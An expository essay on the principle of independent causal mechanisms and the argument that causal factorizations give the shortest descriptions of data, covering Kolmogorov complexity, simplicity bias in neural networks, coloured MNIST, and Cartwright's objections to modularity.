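# Independent causal mechanisms and the claim that causal factorizations are the shortest descriptions of data

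## Causal factorizations, description length and simplicity bias

The principle of independent causal mechanisms assumes that the processes generating different variables carry no information about one another. For example, how healthy the people of a country are carries no information about how health affects sleep. Researchers in causal inference use this principle to work out which of two correlated variables is the cause. If we measure information by the length of computer programs, the principle also implies that the shortest description of several variables' joint distribution describes, one variable at a time, how each depends on its direct causes.

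Neural networks tend to learn simple functions. If the relations that run from cause to effect are also simple to describe, ordinary training might find them. This would matter to machine learning because those relations are the most likely to still hold in another hospital or country. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2025) suggests that compression of this kind may help explain how causal structure emerges in large language models.

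### Causal graphs and what fit cannot decide

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly affects, and the arrows never form a loop. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, treat each variable as the output of an assignment, $X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)$. Here $PA_i$ stands for the direct causes of $X_i$ (its "parents" in the graph) and $U_i$ for noise, meaning whatever affects $X_i$ and does not appear in the graph. The noise terms must be independent of one another; if two of them moved together, the graph would be missing a common cause. From this follows the Markov condition: given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything that does not lie downstream of it. The joint distribution then splits into one factor per variable:

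$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(x_j\mid pa_j)$$

This is the causal factorization, and each factor represents a mechanism, the process that produces one variable from its direct causes.

The laws of probability permit many other factorizations of the same distribution. Liang and colleagues use the example of physical health X and sleep quality Y. Suppose each is either good or poor, and that (with invented numbers) 80% of people are healthy, 75% of the healthy sleep well, and 25% of the unhealthy do. These three numbers specify $P(X)P(Y|X)$. They give a population of 60% healthy good sleepers, 20% healthy poor sleepers, 5% unhealthy good sleepers and 15% unhealthy poor sleepers. The factorization $P(Y)P(X|Y)$ gives the same four percentages from three different numbers, which are that 65% of people sleep well, 12/13 of good sleepers are healthy, and 4/7 of poor sleepers are healthy.

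No sample from this population, however large, can favour one factorization over the other, because both assign every observation the same probability. The only visible difference is that 80%, 75% and 25% are round and 12/13 and 4/7 are not, because whoever invents such an example has to choose the numbers for one factorization and calculate the other's from them. Real processes also generate data in one direction, and the argument about program length is an attempt to find evidence of that direction.

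The two causal directions imply different effects of interventions. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or a third variable such as economic development might affect both. All three causal graphs allow the same distributions over the two variables, but importing storks would raise the birth rate only if storks bring babies.

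With three or more variables, data can rule out some graphs. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) considers the chain X → Z → Y, its reversal X ← Z ← Y, and the fork X ← Z → Y. All three imply that X and Y are independent given Z and imply no other independence, so no independence test can distinguish them. Statisticians call such graphs Markov equivalent. In the graph X → Z ← Y, by contrast, X and Y are independent until one conditions on Z. This pattern, in which two arrows meet at Z and no arrow joins X and Y, is called a v-structure. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) restates a 1990 theorem of Verma and Pearl that two graphs are Markov equivalent if and only if they have the same v-structures and the same skeleton, which is the set of connections without their arrowheads.

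Data from several environments (settings such as countries, each with its own fixed distribution) do not automatically break the tie. Liang and colleagues point out that if we know nothing about which mechanisms changed between environments, all of them might have changed, and we can narrow the candidates no further than the equivalence class. We could assume more, for instance that the functions $f_i$ belong to some restricted family, but they regard this as partly choosing the answer in advance. They attribute the tie to the standard measure of fit, cross-entropy, which counts the bits needed to encode the data given a model but not the bits needed to write down the model. Two programs that compute the same distribution in different ways therefore always tie.

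### Counting the bits of a model

The most general way to count those bits is Kolmogorov complexity, K. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) describes K(x) as roughly the length of the shortest computer program that prints x and halts. A million repetitions of "01" take up two million characters, but a program that prints them needs only about 20 bits for the number of repetitions, plus a fixed number for the instruction to repeat. A list of two million coin tosses would almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself.

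K is uncomputable, meaning that no program can take an arbitrary string and return its K. K also depends on the programming language, though switching languages changes it by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. This constant is negligible for long strings but may not be for short ones, and *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that in practice it can be arbitrarily large. Most equalities in this subject hold only up to such a constant, so they deserve some suspicion when applied to an object as small as a probability table with three entries.

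Algorithmic mutual information is the number of bits that one saves by describing two objects together:

$$I(x:y)=K(x)+K(y)-K(x,y)$$

again up to a constant. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, illustrate it with two people who each write down the same 1,000 binary digits. One would naturally suspect that they had conferred. But suppose the digits turn out to be the start of π in binary. A short program prints them, so K of the string is small, the two copies can share very little information, and coincidence becomes a reasonable explanation. Had the digits been patternless, the copies would have shared about 1,000 bits.

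In the definition, x and y can be written-out tables of $P(X)$ and $P(Y|X)$ as well as data, since such tables are also strings. Janzing and Schölkopf's formal postulate is, in essence, that the tables for the true causal direction share no algorithmic information.

Since nobody can compute K, practical work uses description length. Its simplest form is the two-part code, which uses some bits to state a model and the rest to state the data given that model. For example, recording 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time takes 1,000 bits at one bit per toss. A model with heads at 90% reduces this to about 469 bits, plus perhaps ten to state the 90%. With only ten tosses, nine of them heads, the same model needs about 15 bits in total, compared with 10 for recording each toss. Which model gives the shortest description therefore depends on how much data there is.

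Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the same trade-off for a classifier that predicts a label y from an input x:

$$L(p)+\sum_{(x,y)}-\log_2 p(y\mid x)$$

$L(p)$ is the description length of the model $p$, and the sum is the description length of the labels given the images. The formula doesn't count the description length of the images, whereas the factorizations on the previous pages describe every variable. A model that gives the shortest description of the labels given the images therefore need not give the shortest description of all the variables.

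### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained neural networks to settle on simple functions when several functions fit the data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme case. In the training data, a single threshold on one coordinate was enough to predict the label, while several other coordinates also predicted it but required a more complex rule. When the experimenters scrambled the simple coordinate, the networks' accuracy fell to chance. Accuracy stayed perfect when they scrambled all the complex ones, which showed that the networks had ignored them.

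According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), many treat simplicity bias as a built-in Occam's razor that helps networks generalize, while others blame it for networks' reliance on accidental correlations. Part of the difficulty is that "simple" has no agreed meaning. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that the field lacks even a general definition of a feature, which is why experimenters build semi-artificial datasets in which they can specify the features. Marty and colleagues take simplicity to mean short description length. That is a hypothesis about networks, and one has to measure whether gradient descent, the usual training procedure, favors solutions with short descriptions.

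### Coloured digits

The best known of those semi-artificial datasets comes from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of grey images of handwritten digits. They gave each image a preliminary label, 0 for digits 0 to 4 and 1 for digits 5 to 9, then flipped it with probability 25% to get the final label Y. They then coloured the image red or green according to Y, but used the wrong colour with a probability that depends on the environment. S denotes the digit's shape and C its colour.

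| Environment | Colour disagrees with label | Accuracy using shape alone | Accuracy using colour alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 20% | 75% | 80% |
| Training 2 | 10% | 75% | 90% |
| Test | 90% | 75% | 10% |

Shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same in all the environments. Colour is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes elsewhere. Whether a feature is invariant or spurious depends on which environments are considered. Someone who saw only the first training environment would have no grounds for calling colour spurious, because it would look like the better predictor.

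Ordinary training on the pooled training images gave 87.4% accuracy on those images and 17.1% in the test environment, well below guessing. Predicting from colour alone would give 85% on the pooled images, and no rule based on shape and colour can beat that, so the network must also have memorized some individual images. A network given the same images in grey reached 73.0% in the test environment.

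The causal graph is S → Y → C, and the causal factorization is $P(S)P(Y|S)P(C|Y)$. Only the last factor differs between environments. Predicting Y from S is causal prediction, from cause to effect, while predicting Y from C is anticausal. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) therefore calls this dataset the "anti-causal" version and builds others in which the colour arises differently. People disagree about whether reading real handwriting is causal or anticausal, because the writer's intention causes the pixels, but the pixels cause the annotator's label. In the coloured digits, S causes Y by construction.

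If S is a single bit (low digit or high) and both values are equally common, then the colour is a fair coin in every environment, and the joint distribution can also be factorized in reverse as $P(C)P(Y|C)P(S|Y)$. The three factors are a fair coin, a flip at the environment's own rate, and a flip at 25%. These are the same numbers as in the causal factorization, and again only one factor changes between environments, so at this level of detail the causal factorization is no shorter than its reversal. Any advantage must come from unequal class sizes or from richer variables, such as the images themselves.

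On the pooled training data, a label takes about 0.81 bits to encode given the digit's shape, but only about 0.61 bits given its colour. Shape is not easier to extract than colour either, although ease of extraction is a separate question from invariance. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes a flipped version of the task in which colour is the invariant feature and digit shape is the unreliable one. The two versions are the same abstract problem about two bits, but a network processes colour and digit shape quite differently.

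### The argument as a chain

Put in order, the argument that would lead from independent mechanisms to robust classifiers has four steps:

1. The mechanisms that generate the variables are algorithmically independent.
2. So the causal factorization is a shortest description of the joint distribution.
3. So relations that hold in every environment are cheap to describe.
4. So a learner with a bias toward simplicity picks them.

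Each step in this argument introduces new conditions and needs its own test. The step from independence to a shortest factorization is mathematical, but it concerns Kolmogorov complexity (K), which any experiment has to replace with something computable. The next step, to invariances with short descriptions, requires that there be several environments and that most mechanisms stay the same across them. Reusing those mechanisms then shortens the description because, as Liang and colleagues describe it, a model can store a mechanism once and copy it wherever it recurs. A conditional distribution that differs in each country needs a new description for each.

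A learner's simplicity bias concerns predicting one label rather than describing all the variables, and it depends on what a network finds simple rather than on program length. On the coloured digits, this bias misleads the learner even though the data contain a good invariant feature. It can also help for reasons that have little to do with causes. Marty and colleagues add to the coloured digits a third feature, small watermarks that differ between environments and predict the label very well. A network has to memorize many arbitrary patterns to exploit them. Their theory predicts that a simplicity-biased learner will ignore the watermarks and rely on the shape until the training set is large enough to make that memorization worthwhile.

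## The principle of independent causal mechanisms

The argument that causal factorizations are the shortest descriptions of data starts by assuming the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, the process that generates a system's variables consists of separate modules, one per variable, that neither influence one another nor carry information about one another. The variables usually depend on one another, because the output of one module is often the input of the next. For example, a city's temperature is good evidence of its altitude, but you could know all the physics that makes high places cold without learning anything about where people like to build cities.

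### Altitude and temperature

The altitude and climate of cities make a convenient example because the causal direction is uncontroversial. Let A be a city's altitude and T its climate, either cold or warm. The joint distribution factorizes both as $P(A)P(T|A)$ and as $P(T)P(A|T)$. Lifting a city by a kilometre would make it colder, but warming it with an enormous heating system would not change its altitude. So altitude affects temperature, but not the reverse.

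We can't move a city to a different altitude to see how its climate changes, but comparing two countries comes close. Austrians and Swiss founded their towns in somewhat different places, so the distribution of altitudes $P(A)$ differs between the countries, while the air gets colder with height in the same way in both. In an invented example, every city lies at either 200 or 1,000 metres, and the chance of a cold climate is 20% at 200 metres and 80% at 1,000 metres.

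| | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities at 1,000 m | 20% | 50% |
| Cold cities among those at 1,000 m | 80% | 80% |
| Cold cities among those at 200 m | 20% | 20% |
| Cold cities overall | 32% | 50% |
| Cities at 1,000 m among the cold ones | 50% | 80% |
| Cities at 1,000 m among the warm ones | 6% | 20% |

Bayes' rule shows why the last two rows differ:

$$P(A\mid T)=\frac{P(T\mid A)\,P(A)}{P(T)}$$

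The settlement pattern $P(A)$ appears on the right-hand side, so $P(A|T)$ depends on both the physics and where people founded cities. Half of all cold cities are high in country 1, but that figure would be badly wrong for country 2. The difference in settlement between the countries changes both factors of $P(T)P(A|T)$ but only $P(A)$ in $P(A)P(T|A)$.

### Three readings

The word "independent" covers at least three claims here. On the intervention reading, someone can change one mechanism without changing the others. On the information reading, knowing one mechanism doesn't help describe another, and this applies even to a single country in which nothing ever changes. On the noise reading, the noise terms $U_A$ and $U_T$ in the assignments $A := U_A$ and $T := f(A, U_T)$ must be statistically independent.

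The intervention and noise readings of the principle can hold when the information reading fails, though people often treat the three as one idea. Janzing and Schölkopf mention two machines that emit the same string because the same engineer designed them. A technician could rebuild one machine without affecting the other, and the random disturbances inside them may be unrelated, so the intervention and noise readings can hold. The information reading fails because anyone who has examined one machine can describe the other.

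Someone could pick a device's parts at random from unrelated catalogues and weld them into a box, so that nobody can reach one part without disturbing the rest. The parts would carry no information about one another, but the intervention reading of independence would fail.

The noise reading can also fail on its own. Suppose two thermometers share a power supply with an unsteady voltage. Each has its own calibration, and one can replace either without affecting the other, but their errors rise and fall together. If the mechanism is taken to be the calibration, the information reading still holds. But one can also think of noise as a switch that selects one of several deterministic functions at each moment. Then knowing which function is selected in one thermometer helps predict which is selected in the other, so the information reading fails as well.

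Independent noise also does not settle the causal direction. Without restrictions on the functions, any joint distribution of A and T has a second representation in which T comes first, A is a function of T and noise, and the noise terms are again independent. In the invented countries, this backward representation satisfies the noise reading but no longer fits once people build somewhere else.

Getting from one reading to another requires a premise about where mechanisms come from. If two mechanisms have no physical connection, a change in one can't affect the other. If they also have no common history, and if things share information only when they are causally linked, then the mechanisms share no information either. The objections below mostly concern systems for which one of these premises is false.

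### Autonomy in economics and Pearl's stability

Economists worked out the intervention reading in the 1930s and 1940s. Ragnar Frisch and his colleagues looked for relations that would persist when other parts of the economy changed, and called them autonomous. Trygve Haavelmo explained the idea with a car. On a flat, dry road, one can measure a very accurate relation between throttle position and the car's top speed. But a change to almost any part of the engine will alter that relation, so it's a poor guide to how cars work. The laws that govern the engine's parts are more autonomous.

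Herbert Simon's work on causal order led to a test based on the same idea. The model $X = N_X$, $Y = \theta X + N_Y$ can be rewritten with Y first and still have uncorrelated errors, so the order can't be determined from a single dataset. But if an experiment changes $P(Y|X)$ and not $P(X)$, we can infer that X is the cause. In the example of the cities, a warmer climate would change $P(T|A)$ but not $P(A)$, while $P(T)$ and, in general, $P(A|T)$ would both change. The test can fail if an experimenter changes several mechanisms at once in exactly the proportions that keep the anticausal conditional fixed.

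Judea Pearl requires each relation between a variable and its causes to be a stable and autonomous mechanism, meaning that we can conceive of changing it without changing the others. Janzing and Schölkopf connect their information-based version of the principle to this idea of stability. If a mechanism doesn't depend on the distribution of its inputs, the same conditional distribution can recur under different background conditions with different inputs.

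Most research on causal graphs nevertheless used only the noise reading, which is enough to derive the Markov condition and the independence tests built on it. The information reading attracted attention when researchers tried to tell cause from effect with just two variables, where those tests can't determine the direction because there is no third variable to condition on.

### Initial states and dynamical laws

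In a physical version of the principle, the cause is a system's initial state, the effect is its later state, and the mechanism is the law that turns the initial state into the later one. Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2016), in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics*, postulate that the initial state shares no algorithmic information with the law. They define an initial state as one that has not yet interacted with the dynamics.

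The postulate yields something close to the second law of thermodynamics. Let s be the initial state, D an invertible map that gives the state some fixed time later, and D* the shortest program for D. Then, with a plus sign marking relations that hold up to a constant,

$$K(s)\stackrel{+}{=}K(s\mid D^*)\stackrel{+}{=}K(D(s)\mid D^*)\stackrel{+}{\le}K(D(s))$$

The first equality is the postulate, since knowing the dynamics doesn't shorten the description of s. The second holds because D is invertible, so anyone who has D can compute s from D(s) and D(s) from s. The inequality holds because extra information can't lengthen the shortest description by more than a constant. So the later state is at least as complex as the initial one. The physicist Charles Bennett had proposed treating the Kolmogorov complexity of a microscopic state as its entropy, which would mean that entropy can't fall below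 its initial value.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate this with particles on a grid. Suppose 5,000 particles fill a rectangle of 50 by 100 cells in a grid of 100 by 100. Describing this state by the rectangle's two sides takes about 12 bits. Once the particles have mixed, describing a typical arrangement takes nearly 10,000 bits. A law that took the mixed state back to the rectangle is mathematically possible. But given that law, the mixed state would have a short description ("start from the rectangle and run the law backwards"), and the postulate excludes such a coincidence.

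The direction of time enters through the definition of an initial state. If we instead assumed that the final state was independent of the inverse law, the same proof would show complexity falling. Ordinary experience supports assuming independence for the initial state. Particles carry information about a rough wall's surface only after they bounce off it, which is also why photographs show the past.

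One might object that a person could aim every particle so that the beam leaves the wall perfectly parallel. The incoming beam would then carry information about a wall it had not yet touched. Janzing and colleagues answer that only someone who knew the wall's surface could aim such a beam, so they count the aiming as part of the mechanism and treat the state before the aiming as the initial state.

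To get from single states to probability distributions, Janzing and colleagues imagine many copies of a system, each coupled to its own environment. The starting states of the copies determine $P(\text{cause})$, and the environments together with the law determine $P(\text{effect}|\text{cause})$. If the starting states share no information with the environments and the law, the two distributions share none either, because a short program can compute each distribution from what determines it. The derivation assumes that systems and environments start out independent. Janzing and colleagues expect violations where the two have already interacted, as happens with quantum systems that interact strongly with their surroundings.

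### Systems whose parts fit one another

A thermostat violates the principle. Let O be the outdoor temperature, H the heater's power and I the indoor temperature, and suppose each kilowatt warms the house by g degrees, so that $I = O + gH$. A thermostat set to 20 degrees makes $H = (20 - O)/g$. When it is 0 degrees outside, the heater runs at 10 kilowatts if g is 2, and at 5 if the owner insulates the walls so that g becomes 4. The insulation changes how the heater responds to the weather, so the intervention reading fails. The constant g also appears in both equations, so the information reading fails too.

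A more detailed description of the house restores the principle. Insulating the house does not change the thermostat's rule, which is to switch the heater on below 20 degrees. In a minute-by-minute description with a variable for the switch, that rule and the flow of heat through the walls are separate modules.

Design and evolution are harder cases for the principle, because the parts really do fit together at every level of detail. The Beuchet chair, for example, is an optical illusion made of scattered pieces that someone arranged to look like a single chair from exactly one spot. Proponents concede that the principle may fail when design or evolution has tuned mechanisms to one another. This exempts much of biology and engineering, and probably some popular machine learning datasets, such as those of handwritten digits, since people write digits so that others can read them.

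### Cartwright's case against modularity

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, objects to a more basic idea, that each effect in a causal system must be separately adjustable. *Modularity* (Cartwright, 2001) distinguishes two versions. In the first, for any effect, there could always be another system with the same laws, except that the law for that effect now fixes it at a chosen value. In the second, each effect already has a cause unique to it, which one can vary without disturbing anything else. She argues mainly against the second version, but she also sees no reason to assume that the first always holds.

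Her example is a toaster, in which moving the lever both pushes the rack and breaks the circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so in a working toaster it moves exactly as the lever does, and no other cause can move the rack alone. She also considers a bomb that nobody can defuse. If causation required separate adjustability, either nobody could build such a bomb or its parts would not cause one another to do anything, and she finds both conclusions strange.

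According to Cartwright, Daniel Hausman's defence is that the causes we normally name are only partial. Two effects that share the lever will still differ in their helping conditions and in what could disturb them, and the bolts might count as a cause specific to the rack. Cartwright replies that the bolts are part of what makes the object this toaster, rather than one of the causes at work in it. She also asks what probabilities the bolts are supposed to have. In toasters that meet the design, they are always in place, so there is no variation to exploit. In toasters from a real factory, some will be missing, but perhaps on the same bad days as other parts.

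Experiments don't need separate adjustability either. Suppose an experimenter turns a handle that changes the cause by b units, and divides the observed change in the effect by b. The result is $c + A$, where c is the strength of the cause and A is the handle's effect by other routes, divided by b. If the cause is separately adjustable, A is zero, but the experimenter must still know that it is zero, just as she would have to know any other value. In drug trials, for example, swallowing a pill can help patients by raising their hopes as well as by delivering the medicine. Researchers give the control group a dummy pill, so that the effect of hope cancels when they compare the groups, rather than looking for a way to deliver the medicine that has no psychological effect.

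This dispute bears on how the three readings fit together. Hausman and James Woodward argued in 1999 that the Markov condition is implicit in the idea that people can use causes to manipulate their effects. If they are right, the intervention reading would secure the Markov condition, which researchers usually derive from the noise reading. *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two* (Cartwright, 2009) rejects both conditions and the link between them. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) concede that Cartwright's comments exposed gaps in their argument. They reconstruct it and dispute her claim that the Markov condition typically fails when causes act only with some probability.

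The toaster is a good counterexample to a claim about all causal systems, but a learning algorithm only needs the mechanisms behind its data to change separately often enough to be useful. The bomb that nobody can defuse may still satisfy the information reading. The claim about shortest descriptions rests on that reading, so Cartwright's argument mostly counts against the later claim that relations persist from one environment to the next.

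### The choice of variables

$P(T|A)$ carries over from Austria to Switzerland, but it would not carry over to Ecuador. Quito lies at about 2,850 metres near the equator and is warmer on average than Vienna. Conditioning on latitude as well makes the distribution carry over again, or at least carry over better.

A coarse variable can make a mechanism seem to differ between countries even when the atmosphere is the same. Suppose that a researcher records only whether a city lies above 600 metres, and that in country 2 half of the high cities lie at 2,000 metres, where every city is cold. Then 80% of high cities are cold in country 1 and 90% in country 2, only because the settlement patterns differ.

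Leaving out a common cause has a similar result. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a drug that women take more often than men, where women are also more likely to recover without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the patients are women and that 80% of women and 20% of men take the drug. The drug raises recovery from 70% to 80% among women and from 40% to 50% among men. Of those who take it, 74% recover, against 46% of those who don't, so in a dataset without gender the drug's 10-point benefit looks like 28 points. If men start taking the drug as often as women, recovery among those who take it falls to 65%, although the drug works exactly as before. The principle therefore applies to mechanisms only relative to a set of variables, and it doesn't specify which set is right.

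One could avoid this difficulty by starting from a list of elementary actions and defining the causal structure as the one in which each of them changes a single mechanism. This also removes a circularity, since otherwise one needs a causal model to decide whether an action affected only X. But the intervention reading then becomes true by definition, and the only substantive question left is which actions count as elementary.

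### Whether anything could count against the principle

Janzing and Schölkopf have a general reply to cases in which mechanisms share information. They treat $P(X)$ as a property of a source that emits values of X, and $P(Y|X)$ as a property of a machine that turns each value into a value of Y. Neither property depends on which value is passing from the source to the machine. So if the two properties share information, the passing of values can't explain it, and there must be a further causal link, such as a common designer. On this account, the thermostat and the Beuchet chair are not counterexamples, because the link can be identified in each case.

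But if every dependence between mechanisms is taken as evidence of a link missing from the graph, no observation could refute the principle. Janzing and Schölkopf adopt the independence of mechanisms as a first principle. They point out that it would be circular to defend it by applying the rule that things with shared information have a common past to the source and the machine, because they derive that rule from a model that already assumes independent mechanisms.

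How much information two things share also depends on the background knowledge we assume. The genomes of two strangers share a great deal of information, but not if we already know that both are human. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, someone who sets billiard balls rolling already knows the laws of motion but perhaps not the exact size of the table, so only the size has to be independent of how the balls start. They admit that postulating independence relative to such background knowledge makes their principle "somehow tautologic", but defend it because its mathematical consequences are not trivial.

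Even a single violation of the principle is hard to establish because Kolmogorov complexity K is uncomputable. Showing that two mechanisms share information requires showing that each is complex on its own, and no general procedure can certify that a string has no short program. Any pattern the mechanisms share might have a short program, as the digits of π do, and would then count as little shared information.

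Reichenbach's principle of the common cause, which statisticians use all the time, has the same character. It states that if two variables are correlated, then one causes the other or something else causes both. When people see no common cause, they assume a hidden one and look for it. The assumption is useful because the search can succeed or fail, and a long run of failures would cast doubt on the principle without refuting it.

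Specific hypotheses can still be refuted in the same way. Janzing and Schölkopf would reject the graph X → Y if $P(X)$ and $P(Y|X)$ turned out to share information. If every possible graph failed this test, they would reject all of them and infer a hidden common cause, a biased selection of data or a causal loop. Researchers can also test how often, in ordinary data, the mechanisms look more independent in the true causal direction than in the reverse. They can do this with pairs of variables whose causal direction they already know, such as altitude and temperature, and the result could be no better than chance.

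## Why independent mechanisms would make the causal factorization shortest

If the mechanisms behind a set of variables share no information, describing them together saves nothing. The shortest description of the joint distribution is then a list of separate descriptions, one per mechanism. Lemeire and Dirkx proposed this as a postulate in a preprint that had already vanished from the web when Janzing and Schölkopf took up the idea in 2008. If $PA_j$ stands for the direct causes of $X_j$ in the true causal graph, then

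$$K(P(X_1\mid PA_1))+\dots+K(P(X_n\mid PA_n))\stackrel{+}{=}K(P(X_1,\dots,X_n))$$

The plus sign again marks equality up to a constant. Researchers call this property the algorithmic independence of conditionals.

### The derivation

Take any other graph along which the same distribution factorizes, and let $PA'_j$ be the direct causes of $X_j$ in that graph. A program can compute the joint distribution by running one program for each of the graph's factors and multiplying the results. That is one way of describing the distribution, and K is the length of the shortest way, so

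$$K(P(X_1,\dots,X_n))\stackrel{+}{\le}\sum_{j}K(P(X_j\mid PA'_j))$$

This inequality holds for every factorization and requires no causal assumptions. Under the postulate, the causal factorization reaches the lower limit, so no other factorization can be shorter by more than a constant.

With two variables, we can also work out how much longer the reverse factorization is. Anyone who has the joint distribution can compute $P(Y)$ and $P(X|Y)$ from it, and anyone who has those two can compute the joint distribution. The definition of algorithmic mutual information then gives

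$$K(P(Y))+K(P(X\mid Y))\stackrel{+}{=}K(P(X,Y))+I(P(Y):P(X\mid Y))$$

The same equation holds with X and Y exchanged. The description length of each factorization is therefore that of the joint distribution plus the information its two factors share. If the mechanisms are independent, the two factors of the causal factorization share no information.

The reverse factorization may also contain no repeated information, in which case the two have the same length and comparing their lengths can't identify the causal direction. If the mechanisms aren't independent, for instance because a designer tuned them to one another, the causal factorization can even be longer.

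### Two humps and an S-curve

In Janzing and Schölkopf's main example, the cause X is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Given X, the effect Y follows a bell curve with mean $\mu+\lambda X$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\mu$ is 10, $\lambda$ is 3 and $\sigma$ is 2, Y centres on 7 when X is −1 and on 13 when X is 1. Describing the causal factorization then means describing a fair coin for X, which takes almost no bits, and giving those three numbers for Y given X.

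The reverse factorization starts with $P(Y)$, a curve with two humps, which already requires all three numbers. It also needs the probability of X given Y, which is an S-shaped curve:

$$P(X=1\mid y)=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\tanh\frac{\lambda(y-\mu)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The curve passes through 50% at y = 10 and reaches 82% at y = 11. Two numbers describe it, the midpoint $\mu=10$ and the steepness $\lambda/\sigma^2=0.75$, and both can be calculated from the two humps. The reverse factorization therefore specifies five numbers when three are enough, and its factors share $K(\mu)+K(\lambda/\sigma^2)$ bits.

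If Y were the cause, one process would have produced the two humps, and an unrelated process would have produced an S-curve whose midpoint falls exactly halfway between them and whose steepness matches their width and separation. This coincidence is implausible enough to reject Y as the cause without considering the opposite hypothesis.

Y becomes a plausible cause again if someone sets the S-curve without regard to the humps. Move the midpoint from 10 to 13, for example. Half of the Y values at the top of the upper hump now come with X = −1, so the distribution of Y given X = −1 has one hump near 7 and a lower one near 12, instead of a single bell curve. With Y first, this joint distribution takes five numbers and repeats none of them. With X first, $P(Y|X)$ already takes all five, and $P(X)$ is a sixth number that one could have computed from the others. (Janzing and Schölkopf give the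 detuned distribution six parameters because they draw a new $\lambda$ and a new $\sigma$ for the S-curve, but the curve depends only on the ratio $\lambda/\sigma^2$.)

### How much longer the reverse can be

Two or three repeated numbers are a small saving. Janzing and Schölkopf also construct a case with a much larger one, in which X and Y are strings of n binary digits. Two patternless strings of n bits, c and d, determine the mechanisms. Each digit of c sets the chance that the corresponding digit of X is 1, and each digit of d sets the chance that the machine producing Y flips that digit. With invented percentages:

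| Digit of c | Digit of d | X is 1 | Machine flips | Y is 1 | X is 1, given that Y is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 10% | 26% | 69% |
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 30% | 38% | 37% |
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 10% | 42% | 86% |
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 30% | 46% | 61% |

$P(X)$ depends only on c and $P(Y|X)$ only on d, so the causal factorization takes n + n = 2n bits, plus a fixed number for the percentages. The last two columns have a different value in every row, so each reverse factor determines both c and d and takes 2n bits to describe, for a total of 4n. If the machine flips every digit at the same rate, d no longer matters. The causal factorization then takes n bits and the reverse takes 2n, because c appears in both reverse factors.

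Suppose there are N possible sources of X and M possible machines that turn X into Y. Picking out one of each takes $\log_2 N+\log_2 M$ bits. Every combination of source and machine can produce a different $P(Y)$ and $P(X|Y)$, so each of these two factors has up to $N\cdot M$ possibilities, and picking them out separately can take twice as many bits.

With two variables, the reverse can't be more than twice as long. One can compute $P(Y)$ and $P(X|Y)$ from the joint distribution, so neither takes more bits than the joint distribution does, and the joint distribution takes no more than the two causal factors:

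$$K(P(Y))+K(P(X\mid Y))\stackrel{+}{\le}2\,\big(K(P(X))+K(P(Y\mid X))\big)$$

By the same reasoning, the limit for ten variables is a factor of ten. The bound also means that the causal factorization can't save many bits when the mechanisms are simple. If it takes 20 bits, the reverse takes at most about 40.

Janzing and Schölkopf show that the number of observations needed to get every digit of c right grows only with the logarithm of n. Going from a thousand digits to a million roughly doubles the number needed, so recovering the strings doesn't require the enormous samples that would make them of little practical interest.

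### A common cause that never varies

A similar construction can expose a hidden common cause. Let Z always equal the same patternless string c of n bits, and let X and Y be independently noisy copies of it. Because Z never varies, X and Y are statistically independent, so a correlation test would not detect their common cause.

$P(X)$ and $P(Y)$ each take n bits to describe, because c can be computed from either one. Knowing X doesn't change the probabilities of Y, so the total is 2n bits whether the graph has an arrow from X to Y, an arrow from Y to X or no arrow. But the joint distribution takes only n bits, because a program can store c once. So no graph over X and Y alone satisfies the postulate. A graph that includes Z does, because Z takes n bits and the copying adds only a constant.

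### Endless digits and ties

The postulate is empty if a coin lands heads with a probability whose digits no program can compute, because K is then infinite. Most real numbers are of this kind. Even for computable probabilities, Janzing and Schölkopf find it artificial to call one coin complex because its probability has a long description and another simple because its probability is $1/\pi$.

Janzing and Steudel (2009), in *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory*, require only an approximation. They define $K_\epsilon(P)$ as the length of the shortest program for any distribution within $\epsilon$ of P, where the distance is the number of bits per observation that one wastes by encoding data with the approximation. For a typical member of a family with d free parameters, they show that

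$$K_\epsilon(P)\approx\frac{d}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon=2^{-20}$, about a millionth of a bit, each free number takes roughly 10 bits to describe. The proof of the formula covers variables with finitely many values, but if we cut Y into very fine bins, the two-hump example takes about 30 bits for the causal factorization and 50 for the reverse.

Counting free numbers in this way also shows that the two factorizations are often equally long. Health and sleep quality took three numbers in either order, so both factorizations take about 30 bits. It no longer matters that one set of numbers was round and the other included 12/13, because at a fixed accuracy 12/13 takes as many bits as 80%. In general, if X has a possible values and Y has b, arbitrary tables for $P(X)$ and $P(Y|X)$ contain $(a-1)+a(b-1)=ab-1$ free numbers, and so do the tables for $P(Y)$ and $P(X|Y)$. Independence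 alone therefore doesn't make the causal factorization strictly shorter. Its mechanisms also need some structure, such as a bell curve that shifts without changing its shape, so that they take fewer numbers than full tables.

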